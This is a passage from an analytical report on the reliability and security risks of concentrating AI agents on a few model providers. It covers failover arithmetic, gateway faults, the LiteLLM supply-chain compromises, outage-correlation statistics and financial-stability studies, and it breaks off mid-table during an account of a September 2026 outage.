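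Firms that earn their money from advertising may instead spend too much on security, because it is one of the few ways they can attract customers. Providers that charge for access to their models look more like firms that compete on price. De Cornière and Taylor find that the best fine for such firms is larger than the loss to customers, so a regulator could strengthen providers' incentive to spend on security without breaking them up. The few empirical studies they review on competition and the speed of security patches have conflicting results.

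The model has two firms that end up the same size, so it does not show what happens when one is much larger. But it weakens the assumption that splitting a large provider into competing parts would make each part more careful.

### When the alternatives are worse

If small providers are less secure than large ones, moving agents to them could raise total damage. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021). They kept the mix of software fixed, unlike in the simulations some of them ran of networks that switch software under attack.

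Chen and colleagues simulated an office network of 2,003 computers, made up of ten groups of 200 and three servers. Each office computer ran a browser, an email program, a file-sharing program and a word processor on top of shared libraries and an operating system. Every piece of software had a set chance of containing a flaw, usually 20 per cent. An outside attacker broke into some of the vulnerable machines and then moved through the network. The researchers ran each simulation 100 times and measured the share of applications and operating systems that the attacker controlled at the end.

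In one test, every computer at first ran an operating system with a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, and the attacker ended up with about 37 per cent of the applications. When about half the computers ran a second system with a 40 per cent chance of a flaw, that share rose to 45 per cent, so the more diverse network did 22 per cent worse. Adding a better browser to a network that had used a poor one helped by only about 4 per cent.

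Chen and colleagues compared a single version of each program with ten independently written versions. When all versions had the same chance of a flaw and the attacker could exploit every flaw, diversity made almost no difference to the final damage. Ten versions, each with a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, led to 1.5 times as much damage as one version with a 10 per cent chance. In another comparison, diversity at every layer cut the damage by 39 per cent, but the diversified software also had half the chance of a flaw, so we cannot credit the gain to diversity alone.

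Other results favour diversity. With a single version of everything, the damage jumped suddenly as the attacker gained new ways in, while with ten versions it rose smoothly. When the attacker could exploit only two flaws in each program, ten versions were no better than one, but security improved with more than ten, fastest between 20 and 60. Customers choosing among a handful of AI providers have far fewer options than that, although diversity would start to help at a lower number against an attacker with fewer exploits. If different versions share flaws, the attacker needs fewer exploits and diversity helps less.

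Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, tested a way of arranging software diversity deliberately. They simulated networks that cut links between computers with the same software or with vulnerable neighbours and added links between safer pairs. This worked better than leaving the network alone or changing its links at random. The method relies on knowing how vulnerable each piece of software is, which a company that rents its models usually cannot find out.

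Chen and colleagues built their simulated network from assumptions about how office computers are connected, left out insider attacks, and chose the flaw rates themselves. Their result therefore counts against spreading agents over many providers only if smaller AI providers are less secure than large ones. The scale argument implies that they are, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

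## How using many providers creates failures of its own

Using many providers can cause failures even if the small ones are as reliable as the large ones. Someone has to divide the work among them, move it when one fails and translate between their interfaces, and each of these jobs can go wrong. Suppose every provider, large or small, is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year.

### Needing all of them, or any one of them

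A team of three agents might have one that plans, one that writes code and one that checks the result, each running on a model from a different provider. If the task needs all three, engineers say the providers are in *series*. If each provider works 99 per cent of the time and fails independently of the others, the chance that all three are working is 0.99³, or about 0.9703, so the task fails 2.97 per cent of the time.

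The providers are in *parallel* if any of the three models can do any of the jobs and work moves to whichever is running. The task then fails only when all three are down at once. If they fail independently, that happens 0.01³ of the time, or one time in a million.

The table compares these two arrangements with some others. It assumes independent failures and instant switching.

| How a three-agent task uses its providers | Share of time it fails | Time lost per year |
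|---|---|---|
| One provider runs all three agents | 1% | 88 hours |
| Three providers run one agent each, with no backup | 2.97% | 260 hours |
| Three providers answer the same question, and a majority vote needs two of them | 0.03% | 2.6 hours |
| One provider runs all three agents, and a second can take over | 0.01% | 53 minutes |
| Any of three providers can run any agent | 0.0001% | 32 seconds |
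| Any of three providers can run any agent, but all requests pass through a gateway that is down 0.1% of the time | 0.1% | 9 hours |

Going from one provider to three can therefore triple the downtime or almost eliminate it. Most of the benefit comes from the first backup, which cuts downtime from 88 hours to 53 minutes. A third provider removes less than another hour.

Real systems mix series and parallel arrangements. Copilot's coding agent can use any of several models, but the other layers it needs are in series with the model. A choice of models works as a parallel arrangement only if a person or the software switches to another model when one fails, and the AI Agent Index does not record how many products switch automatically. A multi-agent system that gives each role to the best model for it is in series, unless its builder has set up a backup model for every role.

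Some of these dependencies are easy to miss. If the provider behind the checking agent goes down and the software carries on, the team keeps delivering unchecked code. An availability failure at one provider then becomes an integrity failure for the whole team.

### Too many users arriving at once

When a provider with a share s of the traffic fails, and its users move to the others in proportion to their shares, the load on every remaining provider grows by a factor of

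1 / (1 − s)

When a provider fails and its traffic moves to the others, their load doubles if the failed provider had half the traffic and rises by 25 per cent if it had a fifth.

Suppose a provider with half the traffic fails and the others can handle 1.4 times their normal load. If its users switch, the others can serve 70 per cent of all requests, compared with 50 per cent if nobody switches. But the 30 per cent that fail will then include requests from people who never used the failed provider.

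That is the favourable case, because it assumes that overloaded providers turn away the excess and keep serving the rest. They may slow down or crash instead. If three providers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the traffic and the largest fails, the second has to handle 60 per cent, twice its usual load. If it crashes too, the smallest has to handle five times its usual load.

Retries make this worse, since a program that gets no answer usually sends its request again. In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026), who work for Metriqual, a company that runs its own gateway, describe how this happened in their tests. They moved 100 simultaneous conversations to Google's Gemini, using a free account that accepted 15 requests a minute. Rejected requests were all retried together after exactly two seconds, producing about 3,000 requests a minute. The limit never reset, and eventually their gateway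 software crashed.

The standard remedy is to make each program wait longer after every failure and to add a random delay, so that the retries spread out. Pandey and Singh used

wait = min(30, 2ᵃ + r) seconds

where a is the number of earlier retries and r is a random number between 0 and 1. They call this kind of delay necessary and sufficient to stop the storm, but their evidence does not establish that it is sufficient. They also replaced Gemini with Anthropic's Claude for the final tests, and spreading requests out does not create capacity. At 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes, while five retries under this formula are over in little more than half a minute. No company would choose a free account as its main backup either, so the episode is better evidence of the mechanism than of how often it happens.

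Gateways could also cause *herding*, in which many users switch providers at once. Some gateways choose a provider for each request based on current speed, price or availability. If many gateways rely on the same signals, they may all leave a slow provider at once, overload the next one, and return as soon as the first recovers.

Spare capacity prevents the remaining providers from being overloaded when one fails. With n equal providers, each must be able to carry n / (n − 1) times its normal load to absorb the loss of one. Two providers each need 100 per cent extra capacity, five need 25 per cent and ten need 11 per cent. Adding providers therefore lowers the cost of this reserve, provided they are of similar size.

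### What gets lost when work moves

A request that moves to another provider may reach a model that hasn't received the earlier conversation. Pandey and Singh built their benchmark to measure this problem. They generated 150 artificial conversations of seven to eleven messages. The first message in each contains a fact, such as a favourite cuisine or an invented code name. Unrelated chat follows, and the last message asks for the fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini handles the conversation until that last message. The test software then simulates a failure at OpenAI and sends the question to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

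When the software forwarded the whole conversation, Claude recalled the fact in 744 of 750 cases. In the other six, it left out a detail, such as the day in a date. When the software forwarded only the last message, Claude never recalled the fact.

The score of zero follows from the design, because the model never received the fact it was asked to recall. Pandey and Singh call forwarding only the last message the industry standard, but they also write that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, sends the "identical request" to the next provider. In the chat format they used, each request already contains the full conversation, so the zero is not evidence that existing gateways lose the history.

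The 99.2 per cent figure is more useful, though it covers less than it appears to. The 750 cases are five runs of the same 150 conversations, and both models date from 2024. Recalling a name is also easier than taking over an agent's work. The test included no tool calls or half-finished actions, and each conversation had only one failure.

Moving work is harder when the provider holds part of the history. LiteLLM, an open-source project that offers one interface to over 100 model providers, reported a problem of this kind with OpenAI's Responses API in February (LiteLLM, 2026). The API can return parts of a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which only the organisation account that created them can use again. When LiteLLM spread a conversation over several accounts, follow-up requests that reached the wrong one failed completely. The accounts all ran OpenAI's models, so this kind of history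 does not move freely even within one developer's services.

Errors in translation between providers can also raise costs without interrupting service. For six days in July 2026, LiteLLM rearranged the instructions that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sent to Claude through Amazon's cloud. The answers were still correct, but the change broke *prompt caching*, which lets a provider reuse work it has already done on earlier parts of a conversation. For the customers who reported the fault, the share of requests that could reuse earlier work fell from about 90 per cent to between 25 and 45 per cent, and daily spending doubled or tripled, with no other symptoms.

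*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) catalogues five faults of this kind, classified by where they start and whether ordinary monitoring would detect them. A *loud* failure produces an error or a crash. In a *silent* failure, the system reports success although the content is wrong.

| Where the fault starts | What happens | Loud or silent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | One slow operation freezes the gateway, and other requests time out | Loud | LiteLLM bug report |
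| Streaming of answers | The gateway merges the instructions for several tools into one unusable string | Silent | LiteLLM bug report |
| Conversation history | Simultaneous requests overwrite or mix up one another's history | Silent | Pandey and Singh's own tests |
| Model behaviour | No case met their standard of proof | – | – |
| Limits and costs | After errors at a provider, a counter of active requests never goes back down, and the gateway ends up refusing everything | Loud | LiteLLM bug report |
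| Limits and costs | Many programs retry at the same moment and overload the provider | Loud | Pandey and Singh's own tests |

They argue that silent failures are the most dangerous and that bug trackers undercount them, because people don't report failures they don't notice. That is plausible, but five cases cannot show how common silent or visible failures are. Their best example comes from their own test software. With five conversations at once, nearly every fact survived the move to another provider. With 100, only about 28 per cent did, because the software was mixing the conversations together. Every request was marked as successful, and they found the fault only because they were measuring recall.

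### The gateway becomes a hub

An organisation that uses three model providers equally has an H of 0.33 at the model layer. If it reaches all three through one gateway, its H at the gateway layer is 1.

The table of downtimes also makes gateways look more reliable than they are, because it treats their failures as independent of the providers' failures. Both "limits and costs" faults in the catalogue begin with errors at a provider. LiteLLM describes a worse case from September 2026, in which the gateway broke down for one large customer while a provider kept failing. The gateway kept retrying, and a bug made its record of the failed attempts roughly double in size with each retry. A database that the gateway relied on was unreachable at the same time. The customer's servers ran out of memory in two waves over three days, and one process reached 61 gigabytes.

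Gateways also attract attackers because each one needs credentials for every provider it connects to. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the LiteLLM library on the PyPI registry. The code collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machines that installed it and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that they believed the attack started when a compromised copy of Trivy, a separate security scanner, ran inside the system that builds LiteLLM's releases. This gave the attackers the credentials for publishing releases. They named three weaknesses in the system: all the build steps shared one environment, the publishing credentials were permanent and stored there, and the system did not require a known version of Trivy.

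An engineer at the company FutureSearch found the attack while investigating a frozen laptop. The laptop had downloaded the second malicious version six minutes after its release, because another tool depended on LiteLLM (FutureSearch, 2026). Many others were exposed in the same indirect way. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* reports that 2,337 packages on PyPI depended directly on LiteLLM, and that 88 per cent of them would have accepted the malicious versions. A mistake in the malware caused the freeze, so a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

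Accounts of the scale differ. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, and LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also puts the exposure at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and over 119,000 downloads. Download counts are a poor measure of the number of victims because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected.

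SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an analysis by a security vendor, links more than 2,500 organisations to the theft but claims that 95 per cent of those affected were exposed before the malicious versions appeared. Nobody else appears to have confirmed this. If it is right, most of the damage came through another route, and the episode is weaker evidence of how widely an attack on a hub like LiteLLM can spread.

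Customers who used LiteLLM's hosted service or its official container image, a ready-made package of the whole gateway, were unaffected because neither fetched the latest version from PyPI. Afterwards the company promised separate build environments, short-lived credentials and signed releases that users could verify.

Another malicious version of LiteLLM appeared on 21 October 2026. LiteLLM's own release system built, signed and published it, this time to the container registries as well as PyPI. The signature, which was supposed to protect users, made the malware look legitimate. Customers on the private enterprise release were unaffected, and the company pulled the bad version the same day.

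An organisation that called a single model provider directly would have avoided both attacks, unless some other tool it used had installed LiteLLM. Using several providers gave people a reason to install a tool like LiteLLM, though it did not require LiteLLM itself.

### What the remedies cost

Defenders of using many providers can reply that most of these failures come from doing it badly. Lost history is the easiest to fix. If the customer keeps the whole conversation and sends it to the new model, that model can pick up most of what it needs. The customer then pays for the new provider to process the full history again, because that provider has no cached work to reuse. The July fault roughly shows how expensive this can be for long coding sessions, though after a switch the extra cost falls as the new provider builds up its own cache.

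Common interfaces reduce the work of translating between providers, but they tend to cover only the features all providers offer. Encrypted reasoning and prompt caching caused trouble because they work differently across providers. A builder can avoid such features and lose their benefits, or use them and accept that some work will not transfer to another provider. Even through a common interface, two models can respond differently to the same instructions.

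That difference is one reason to test failover in advance. Tests need to resemble real use, because the mixed-up conversations Pandey and Singh found did not appear when only five were running at once. An organisation with ten agents and three providers has 30 combinations to check, compared with ten for a single provider, and it has to check again whenever a provider updates a model. Few organisations seem to do this kind of testing, given that most of the UK financial firms surveyed had not even tested a plan for leaving a cloud provider.

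Reserving capacity with a second provider is a direct way to avoid overload. If the main provider is down 1 per cent of the time, paying for a reserve every hour is worthwhile only if an hour of outage costs more than 100 times as much as an hour of reserve. That could be true for a bank's payment checks but is unlikely for an internal chatbot. An unreserved account with a second provider costs almost nothing, but during an outage the customer competes for capacity with everyone else who has just lost the same main provider.

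To guard against malicious updates, PyPI recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new version. A three-day wait would have kept out all three malicious LiteLLM versions, because the registry or the company removed each within a day. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes exceptions, and it works only if somebody examines new versions in the meantime.

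An organisation can also keep a direct connection to one provider that bypasses the gateway. In the example with three interchangeable providers, this cuts the expected loss from about nine hours a year to about six minutes, if the gateway and the provider fail independently. It does not protect against stolen credentials.

Most of these costs are about the same for small and large organisations, as are the security costs that favour large providers. Small firms will therefore tend to buy failover, testing and reserved capacity as a package from a gateway company. If many firms choose the same gateway company, they will all depend on a new hub, even though they hired it to depend less on an existing one.

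## Many small failures against a few large ones

In the simplest case, there are no gateways, backups or switching, so every customer uses one provider and stops whenever that provider stops. As before, all providers are down for the same fraction of the time, p. Each customer then loses the same number of hours a year, whether it shares its provider with thousands of others or with nobody. Concentration only changes how many other customers are down during the same hours.

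### The average and the spread

Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the providers' shares of customers, as in the formula for H. Let X₁ be 1 while provider 1 is down and 0 while it is working, and likewise for the others. The share of customers who are down at any moment is

D = s₁X₁ + s₂X₂ + … + sₙXₙ

Each X is 1 for a fraction p of the time, so its average is p. The shares add up to 1, so the average of D is also p. This average does not depend on H, so the equal averages in the hundred-agent example hold for any mixture of large and small providers.

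The spread around that average does depend on concentration. Statisticians measure it by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For a single provider with every customer, the variance is p(1 − p). With several providers, each contributes p(1 − p) times its squared share, and each pair contributes a further amount that depends on how closely their failures go together. Call that correlation r. It is 0 if two providers fail independently and 1 if they always fail at the same time. If r is the same for every pair,

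variance of D = p(1 − p) × [sum of sᵢ² + r × (sum of sᵢsⱼ over different providers)]

The first sum is H. The products of all the shares, including each share times itself, add up to 1, so the products over different providers add up to 1 − H. This gives

variance of D = p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

H is the chance that two customers picked at random share a provider, in which case they always go down together. For the other 1 − H of pairs, r measures how strongly their providers' failures are linked. If r is 0, five equal providers have a fifth of the variance of a single one. If r is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever H is, so five providers have the same variance as one.

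If each provider is down a fraction p of the time, and outages at any two providers have correlation r, then when one is down, the chance that another is down too is p + r(1 − p). With p at 1 per cent and r at 0.3, that chance is about 31 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for independent providers. An r of 0.3 could arise if about 30 per cent of each provider's downtime came from events that stopped all of them at once, such as the failure of a cloud they all rent. Measuring r for real AI services requires outage records.

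The table shows what these numbers mean over a year, with p at 1 per cent throughout.

| Share of customers down | One provider | Five equal, independent providers | Five equal providers, 30% of downtime in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | never | 421 hours | 298 hours |
| Two fifths | never | 8.5 hours | 4 hours |
| Three or four fifths | never | 5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Everyone | 88 hours | almost never | 26 hours |
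| Downtime of each customer | 88 hours | 88 hours | 88 hours |

With five independent providers, at least one is down for about 430 hours a year, compared with 88 hours for a single provider. Each customer still loses 88 hours, but the market would look much less reliable to anyone who counted outages in the news.

### How much more reliable a single provider must be

If harm is proportional to the share of customers down, an hour in which everyone is down does as much harm as five hours in which a fifth of customers are down. A single provider then only has to be as reliable as the five it replaces to do no more harm than they did.

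The spread matters if harm grows faster than the share affected. Suppose harm is proportional to the square of D, so that an outage twice as wide does four times the damage. The average of a squared quantity is its variance plus its squared mean, so

average of D² = p² + p(1 − p)[H + r(1 − H)]

For five equal, independent providers with p at 1 per cent, the average D² is 0.0001 + 0.0099 × 0.2 = 0.00208. A single provider that is down a fraction q of the time has D equal to 1 during those hours and 0 otherwise, so its average D² is q. To break even, it can be down at most 0.208 per cent of the time, or about 18 hours a year. Each of the five is down for about 88 hours a year, about 4.8 times as long.

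If r is 0.3, the bracket rises from 0.2 to 0.44 and the average to 0.00446. The single provider then breaks even at 39 hours a year, so it must be about 2.2 times more reliable. Shared causes reduce the reliability advantage it needs because they remove much of the benefit of having five providers. The next table gives the break-even factor for other cases.

| Alternative to a single provider | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
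|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal providers | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Five equal providers | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Ten equal providers | 9.2 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| A very large number of tiny providers | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

A modest correlation between providers limits how much adding more of them can reduce variance. When r is 0.3, even an unlimited number of providers gives the same variance as about 3.3 equal, independent ones.

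A dominant provider needs a smaller reliability advantage than a monopoly does to match five equal, independent providers. If it serves 60 per cent of customers, and four rivals with 10 per cent each are down 1 per cent of the time, it has to be only about 2.2 times more reliable than they are.

Economies of scale could plausibly deliver gains of this size. If outages behaved like breaches, the factor of 2.2 from the weaker Gordon–Loeb formula would be well short of what a single provider needs to match five independent rivals, but almost exactly enough at r = 0.3. The stronger formula's factor of five would be just enough in both cases.

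### What the square stands for

Squaring D is convenient, but it also describes a particular situation. Suppose a job can go to either of two firms picked at random, each running its agents on one provider. The job fails only if both firms are down, and the chance of that is the average of D². If a third firm could also do the job, the chance would be the average of D³, and a single provider would have to be about 22 times more reliable than each of five independent ones to do as well. People therefore lose more from an outage that hits every firm at once when they normally have more substitutes.

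The result reverses if a job needs both firms, for example when one firm's agent places an order and the other's ships it. If both firms use a single provider that is down 1 per cent of the time, 1 per cent of jobs fail. With five independent providers, each down 1 per cent of the time, about 1.8 per cent fail. A single provider could therefore be down about 1.8 times as often as each of the five without causing more jobs to fail.

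Whether concentration hurts therefore depends partly on whether agents can replace one another or have to work together. Real economies contain both kinds of work, and nobody seems to have measured how much of each AI agents do.

### Does harm grow faster than scale?

Limited repair capacity is one reason to think that simultaneous failures do more total damage than the same failures spread over time. Suppose a technician needs an hour to restore each of ten systems. If they fail on ten different days, the total loss is ten system-hours. If they all fail at once, the last one waits ten hours and the total is 55. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management* includes repair resources in a model of a firm that can run uniform or varied software. In this model, uniform software raises the expected loss, so even a firm that cared only about its average loss would want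 some variety. Insurance, by contrast, leaves the expected loss unchanged and helps only firms that dislike risk.

When a hosted model fails, one repair by the provider restores service for every customer, so they don't queue for separate repairs. The backlog then forms at the customers, who have to restart jobs and check half-finished work, often with help from the same consultants and support desks.

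Insuring against a few large failures also takes more reserves than insuring against many small ones, even when the average payout is the same. Suppose an insurer covers 100 firms against outages and wants enough reserves for all but one moment in a thousand. With five equal, independent providers, it needs enough to cover 20 firms, because two or more providers are down at once slightly less than 0.1 per cent of the time. With one provider, it needs enough to cover all 100.

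Insurers seem to worry more about one failure that hits many clients than about a large loss at a single client. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and singled out reliance on a few foundation models as the one genuinely new difficulty. They also cite a specialist at the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but could not readily price a provider's mistake that hit many. Their evidence is mostly public statements and filings, which show how insurers position themselves rather than what they would pay. Trout and colleagues, who want insurers to exclude these widespread losses, think insurers can still pool the remaining risks of the many firms that build and use agents.

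Knock-on stoppages can make dependence on a few providers either more or less harmful. If a market can work without one participant but stops when three are missing, harm jumps once an outage is wide enough, and concentration makes such an outage more likely. If one missing participant is enough to stop everyone else, a small outage already does most of the possible damage, and having more providers creates more chances for one to happen. The hundred-agent example was close to this second case, since losing a fifth of the agents eventually stopped about 90 of them.

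A wide outage may also do less harm per customer than a narrow one. People notice it and trace it to the provider sooner because thousands of customers complain within minutes, while the only customer affected by a small fault may spend an hour searching its own systems. A firm that misses a deadline along with its whole industry can expect an extension, and a trading partner who is also down isn't waiting for an answer. Authorities can also coordinate a response to one large event more easily than to hundreds of unrelated ones.

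### Banks and the cloud

Financial economists studied a similar problem when banks began moving their computing to AWS, Google and Microsoft. In *Systemic consequences of outsourcing to the cloud*, a column on the economics site VoxEU, Danielsson and Macrae accept most of the case for large providers but conclude that the move "lowers volatility and fattens the tails", with fewer small failures and rarer but more damaging large ones.

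In the formula, the cloud lowers p and raises H. Each bank is better off because its own downtime depends only on p. But the variance for the whole banking system rises unless p falls by about as much as the bracket grows, so "volatility" here has to mean the risk each bank faces individually.

Danielsson and Macrae give several reasons why a shared failure would be harder to handle. Using different systems partly protects banks from failing together, much as variety protects a herd from disease. In a crisis, all of a provider's clients would demand help at once, and finance would probably be helped after defence, government and physical infrastructure. Banks that outsource also lose the experts who used to improvise repairs, and the staff of a provider that seldom fails get little practice at handling emergencies.

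They call a crisis systemic only if it is severe enough to cause a recession. A typical OECD country has one about every 43 years, and in the largest economies the cost reaches trillions of dollars. Even the loss of a payment system would usually not cause one, because authorities can provide emergency cash, relax rules temporarily and rehearse failures beforehand. A systemic crisis is more likely when two problems coincide. Their example is autumn 2008, when demand for banknotes brought the Bank of England and the European Central Bank within a few hours of running out. A major computing failure then could have been far worse than in a calm year.

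The Systemic Risk Centre's summary of the column says it concludes that catastrophic events are more likely, but the column itself says major failures are rarer. Both could be true if large failures were fewer but more of them were wide enough to cause a crisis. The column contains no model or outage data, so it cannot show whether this happens.

Asensio, Bouveret and Harris (2021), in *Cloud outsourcing and financial stability risks*, built such a model for ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The model covers 20 members of a clearing house, which stands between buyers and sellers and collects collateral from both. If several members cannot post collateral, the clearing house may have to sell off their positions at a loss. They defined a systemic event as at least three members being down at the same time.

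They assumed that members running their own systems had a 0.18 per cent chance of a new outage each hour and a 78 per cent chance of repairing it within the next hour. For cloud providers, they used Google Cloud's published records, which gave figures of 0.056 per cent and 24 per cent. Providers failed about a third as often but took about three times as long to recover. On these rounded figures, both arrangements are down about 0.23 per cent of the time, or 20 hours a year per member, so the comparison comes close to holding p fixed while H changes.

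Sharing providers makes simultaneous outages far more common. Counting outages of any length, three or more of 20 independent members would be down together for about seven minutes a year. If the same members shared five providers, one provider's failure would stop four of them, and this would happen for about 100 hours a year. Asensio and colleagues counted only simultaneous outages that lasted at least two hours, and found that systemic events became about 1,000 times more likely with cloud providers. If every member had an instant backup with another, independent provider, the risk fell back to roughly its original level.

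The length of outages also mattered. If only outages of at least eight hours counted, a provider had to be almost perfect to match members that fixed most faults within an hour. If members instead repaired faults as slowly as the cloud did, the provider could match them by doubling its repair rate, but not by halving its number of outages.

Several assumptions enlarge the gap. The model treats the members' own outages as independent, which Asensio and colleagues say overstates the risk that the cloud adds. It also assumes that every provider outage hits all clients, excludes Google services that had no outages, and leaves out any response from authorities, who would probably arrange manual transfers. The published article also gives inconsistent minimums, with four members and five providers in its table of settings but three members and four providers in parts of the text.

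A member may decide that a backup is not worth its price even when the whole system would gain if everyone bought one, because part of the benefit goes to other members.

### 256 agents on one model

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) quantify the argument that a shared fault does not average out. They calculate how much capital each agent would need to cover the fleet's recoverable financial losses at the 99 per cent level. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

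| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent alone | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one base model | $782 |

As the independent fleet grows, the capital it needs per agent falls towards the average loss of $59. The shared fleet needs $782 per agent, about five times as much as the independent one. Nagaraj and Lee describe a shared fleet as earning essentially no credit for diversification, but $782 is only about a third of what a lone agent needs, so pooling still reduces the capital needed per agent a good deal.

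The figures come from a simulation of customer-service agents that can move money, run with illustrative settings. Each session has 12 steps at which an agent could do harm, and 3 per cent of sessions come under attack. During an attack, the chance of a harmful financial action at each step rises from 0.4 to 18 per cent. The recoverable share of the damage falls from 85 to 25 per cent, and each harmful action reaches two and a half times as far.

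A hidden common factor determines when attacks come. Nagaraj and Lee set the correlation of the underlying risk at 0.55, which is not the same as r in the formula above. At that correlation, when one agent on the shared model is under attack, a second has roughly a 23 per cent chance of being under attack too, compared with 3 per cent in the independent fleet.

The fivefold gap depends on the simulation's assumption that agents on the shared model are attacked as often as agents on 256 separate ones, so the provider's size neither makes it safer nor attracts more attackers. The simulation also compares one model with 256, while a real buyer chooses among a handful. Going from one model to five equal, independent ones would cut the part of the spread that comes from shared attacks by a factor of about 2.2. The capital figures leave out irreversible payments, because Nagaraj and Lee argue that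 a reserve cannot undo such harm and that only prevention helps.

Separate models do not guarantee independence in Nagaraj and Lee's theory either. Agents increasingly read and react to one another's output, and the theory considers a fleet in which every agent runs a different model but copies its peers more in bad conditions. Nagaraj and Lee assume agents pass on 10 per cent of their peers' average behaviour in normal times and 60 per cent in the worst 3 per cent of cases. The average harm is then 0.173 on their scale, while the worst 5 per cent of cases average 0.292, however large the fleet becomes. Splitting the agents into 16 groups with separate environments removes most of that gap, but changing their models does not reduce it. The gap disappears if copying does not rise under stress, and Nagaraj and Lee call that rise a conjecture.

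## Do rival AI services go down together?

A backup provider is useful only if it is running when the main one fails. The correlation r in the variance formula measures how strongly providers tend to fail together. Estimating r takes outage records from several providers over the same period. The big AI companies publish records of faults and repairs on their status pages.

### Eight services up to August 2024

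In *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) used their own software to collect every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play characters, had published up to 31 August 2024. The reports cover eight services, with records starting in February 2021 for OpenAI's API, February 2023 for ChatGPT, July 2023 for Anthropic's services and October 2023 for Character.AI.

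The median incident took 1.32 hours to resolve for ChatGPT and 0.93 hours for Claude. At all three companies, over 90 per cent of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6 to 8 per cent lasted more than a day. ChatGPT had about eight incidents a month and Claude about six and a half, with mean gaps between incidents of 4.0 and 4.8 days. But Chu and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT failed less often than Claude, which fits the median gap (2.04 days against 1.74).

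To see whether services failed together, the study counted the days on which two services both had an outage. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had an outage on 29 days. The table compares how often each of the other services had an outage on those days with how often it had one across all the days in its own records.

| Service | Outages on Claude's 29 outage days | Share of the 29 | Share of all days in its own record |
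|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Console | 26 | 90% | 6% |
| Anthropic API | 24 | 83% | 6% |
| ChatGPT | 7 | 24% | 11% |
| OpenAI API | 3 | 10% | 7% |
| Character.AI | 0 | 0% | 9% |

Anthropic's three services usually failed together. When one had an outage, each of the others also had one on the same day more than 80 per cent of the time. About 72 per cent of Anthropic's incidents affected all three services, whereas only 8 per cent of OpenAI's affected all four of its services in the data. Keeping Anthropic's API as a backup for the Claude chatbot therefore gave customers very little protection.

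Between companies, Chu and colleagues saw no correlation, and they suggested that users could rely on one company's service as a backup for another's.

### Seven shared days

The paper's own table shows some overlap. ChatGPT had an outage on 24 per cent of the days when Claude did, more than twice its overall rate of 11 per cent. They shared seven outage days, when about three would be expected if they failed independently. Chance alone would produce seven or more about one time in 30. It would produce five or more one time in five, so the result depends on a couple of days.

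The comparison also mixes two periods. ChatGPT's 11 per cent outage rate covers 565 days, but Claude's record covers only the last 418 of them. ChatGPT's outages became more frequent as its traffic grew, so its rate during those 418 days was probably higher. In the extreme case, where all 63 of its outage days fell within Claude's record, chance alone would produce an average of 4.4 shared outage days, and seven or more about one time in eight.

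Both companies also had more incidents on weekdays. If neither had failed at a weekend, the expected overlap would rise by 40 per cent, because all the outages would fall on five days out of seven. If weekend days had half as many outages as weekdays, it would rise by only about 7 per cent. Both companies also had more of their bad days towards the end of the period, which raises the expected overlap too. Anthropic's availability fell after April 2024, possibly because of new products and a sharp rise in demand, and ChatGPT's incidents were increasing.

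A customer choosing a backup service should count failures that coincide because of weekday patterns or growth, even though a statistician would remove those effects when looking for a real link between the two companies. If both services are most likely to fail on a busy Tuesday, the backup is least reliable when the customer has the most work to move.

If each day is counted as either having an outage or not, the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude is between 0.07 and 0.11, depending on how many of ChatGPT's outage days fell in the shared period. That is close to the r = 0.1 column in the break-even table, where a single provider has to be 3.5 times as reliable as each of five equal ones. But the formula uses the correlation between moments of downtime, which may be higher or lower than the correlation between days, because two services can fail on the same day without being down at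 the same time. ChatGPT's outages lasted 74 minutes on average and Claude's 101. If both started at random within the same eight-hour working day, they would overlap about one time in three, so the seven days when both services had outages might contain only two or three overlaps.

Sharing a cloud provider did not make Claude and Character.AI fail together during the months in the data. Anthropic and Character.AI both used Google Cloud, but their services never had an outage on the same day, whereas chance would have produced up to 2.6 such days.

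### 3 September 2026

Two years later, three rival services went down on the same morning. The table gives the times in Pacific Time, based on the companies' statements, ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*. Many reports still use the name xAI for SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok.

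| Service | Start | End | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (website, API, Claude Code, Cowork) | 6:23 or 6:26 | 9:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
| Grok (website, mobile apps, API, Grok on X) | About 6:30 | 10:05 | Outage at its Memphis data centre |
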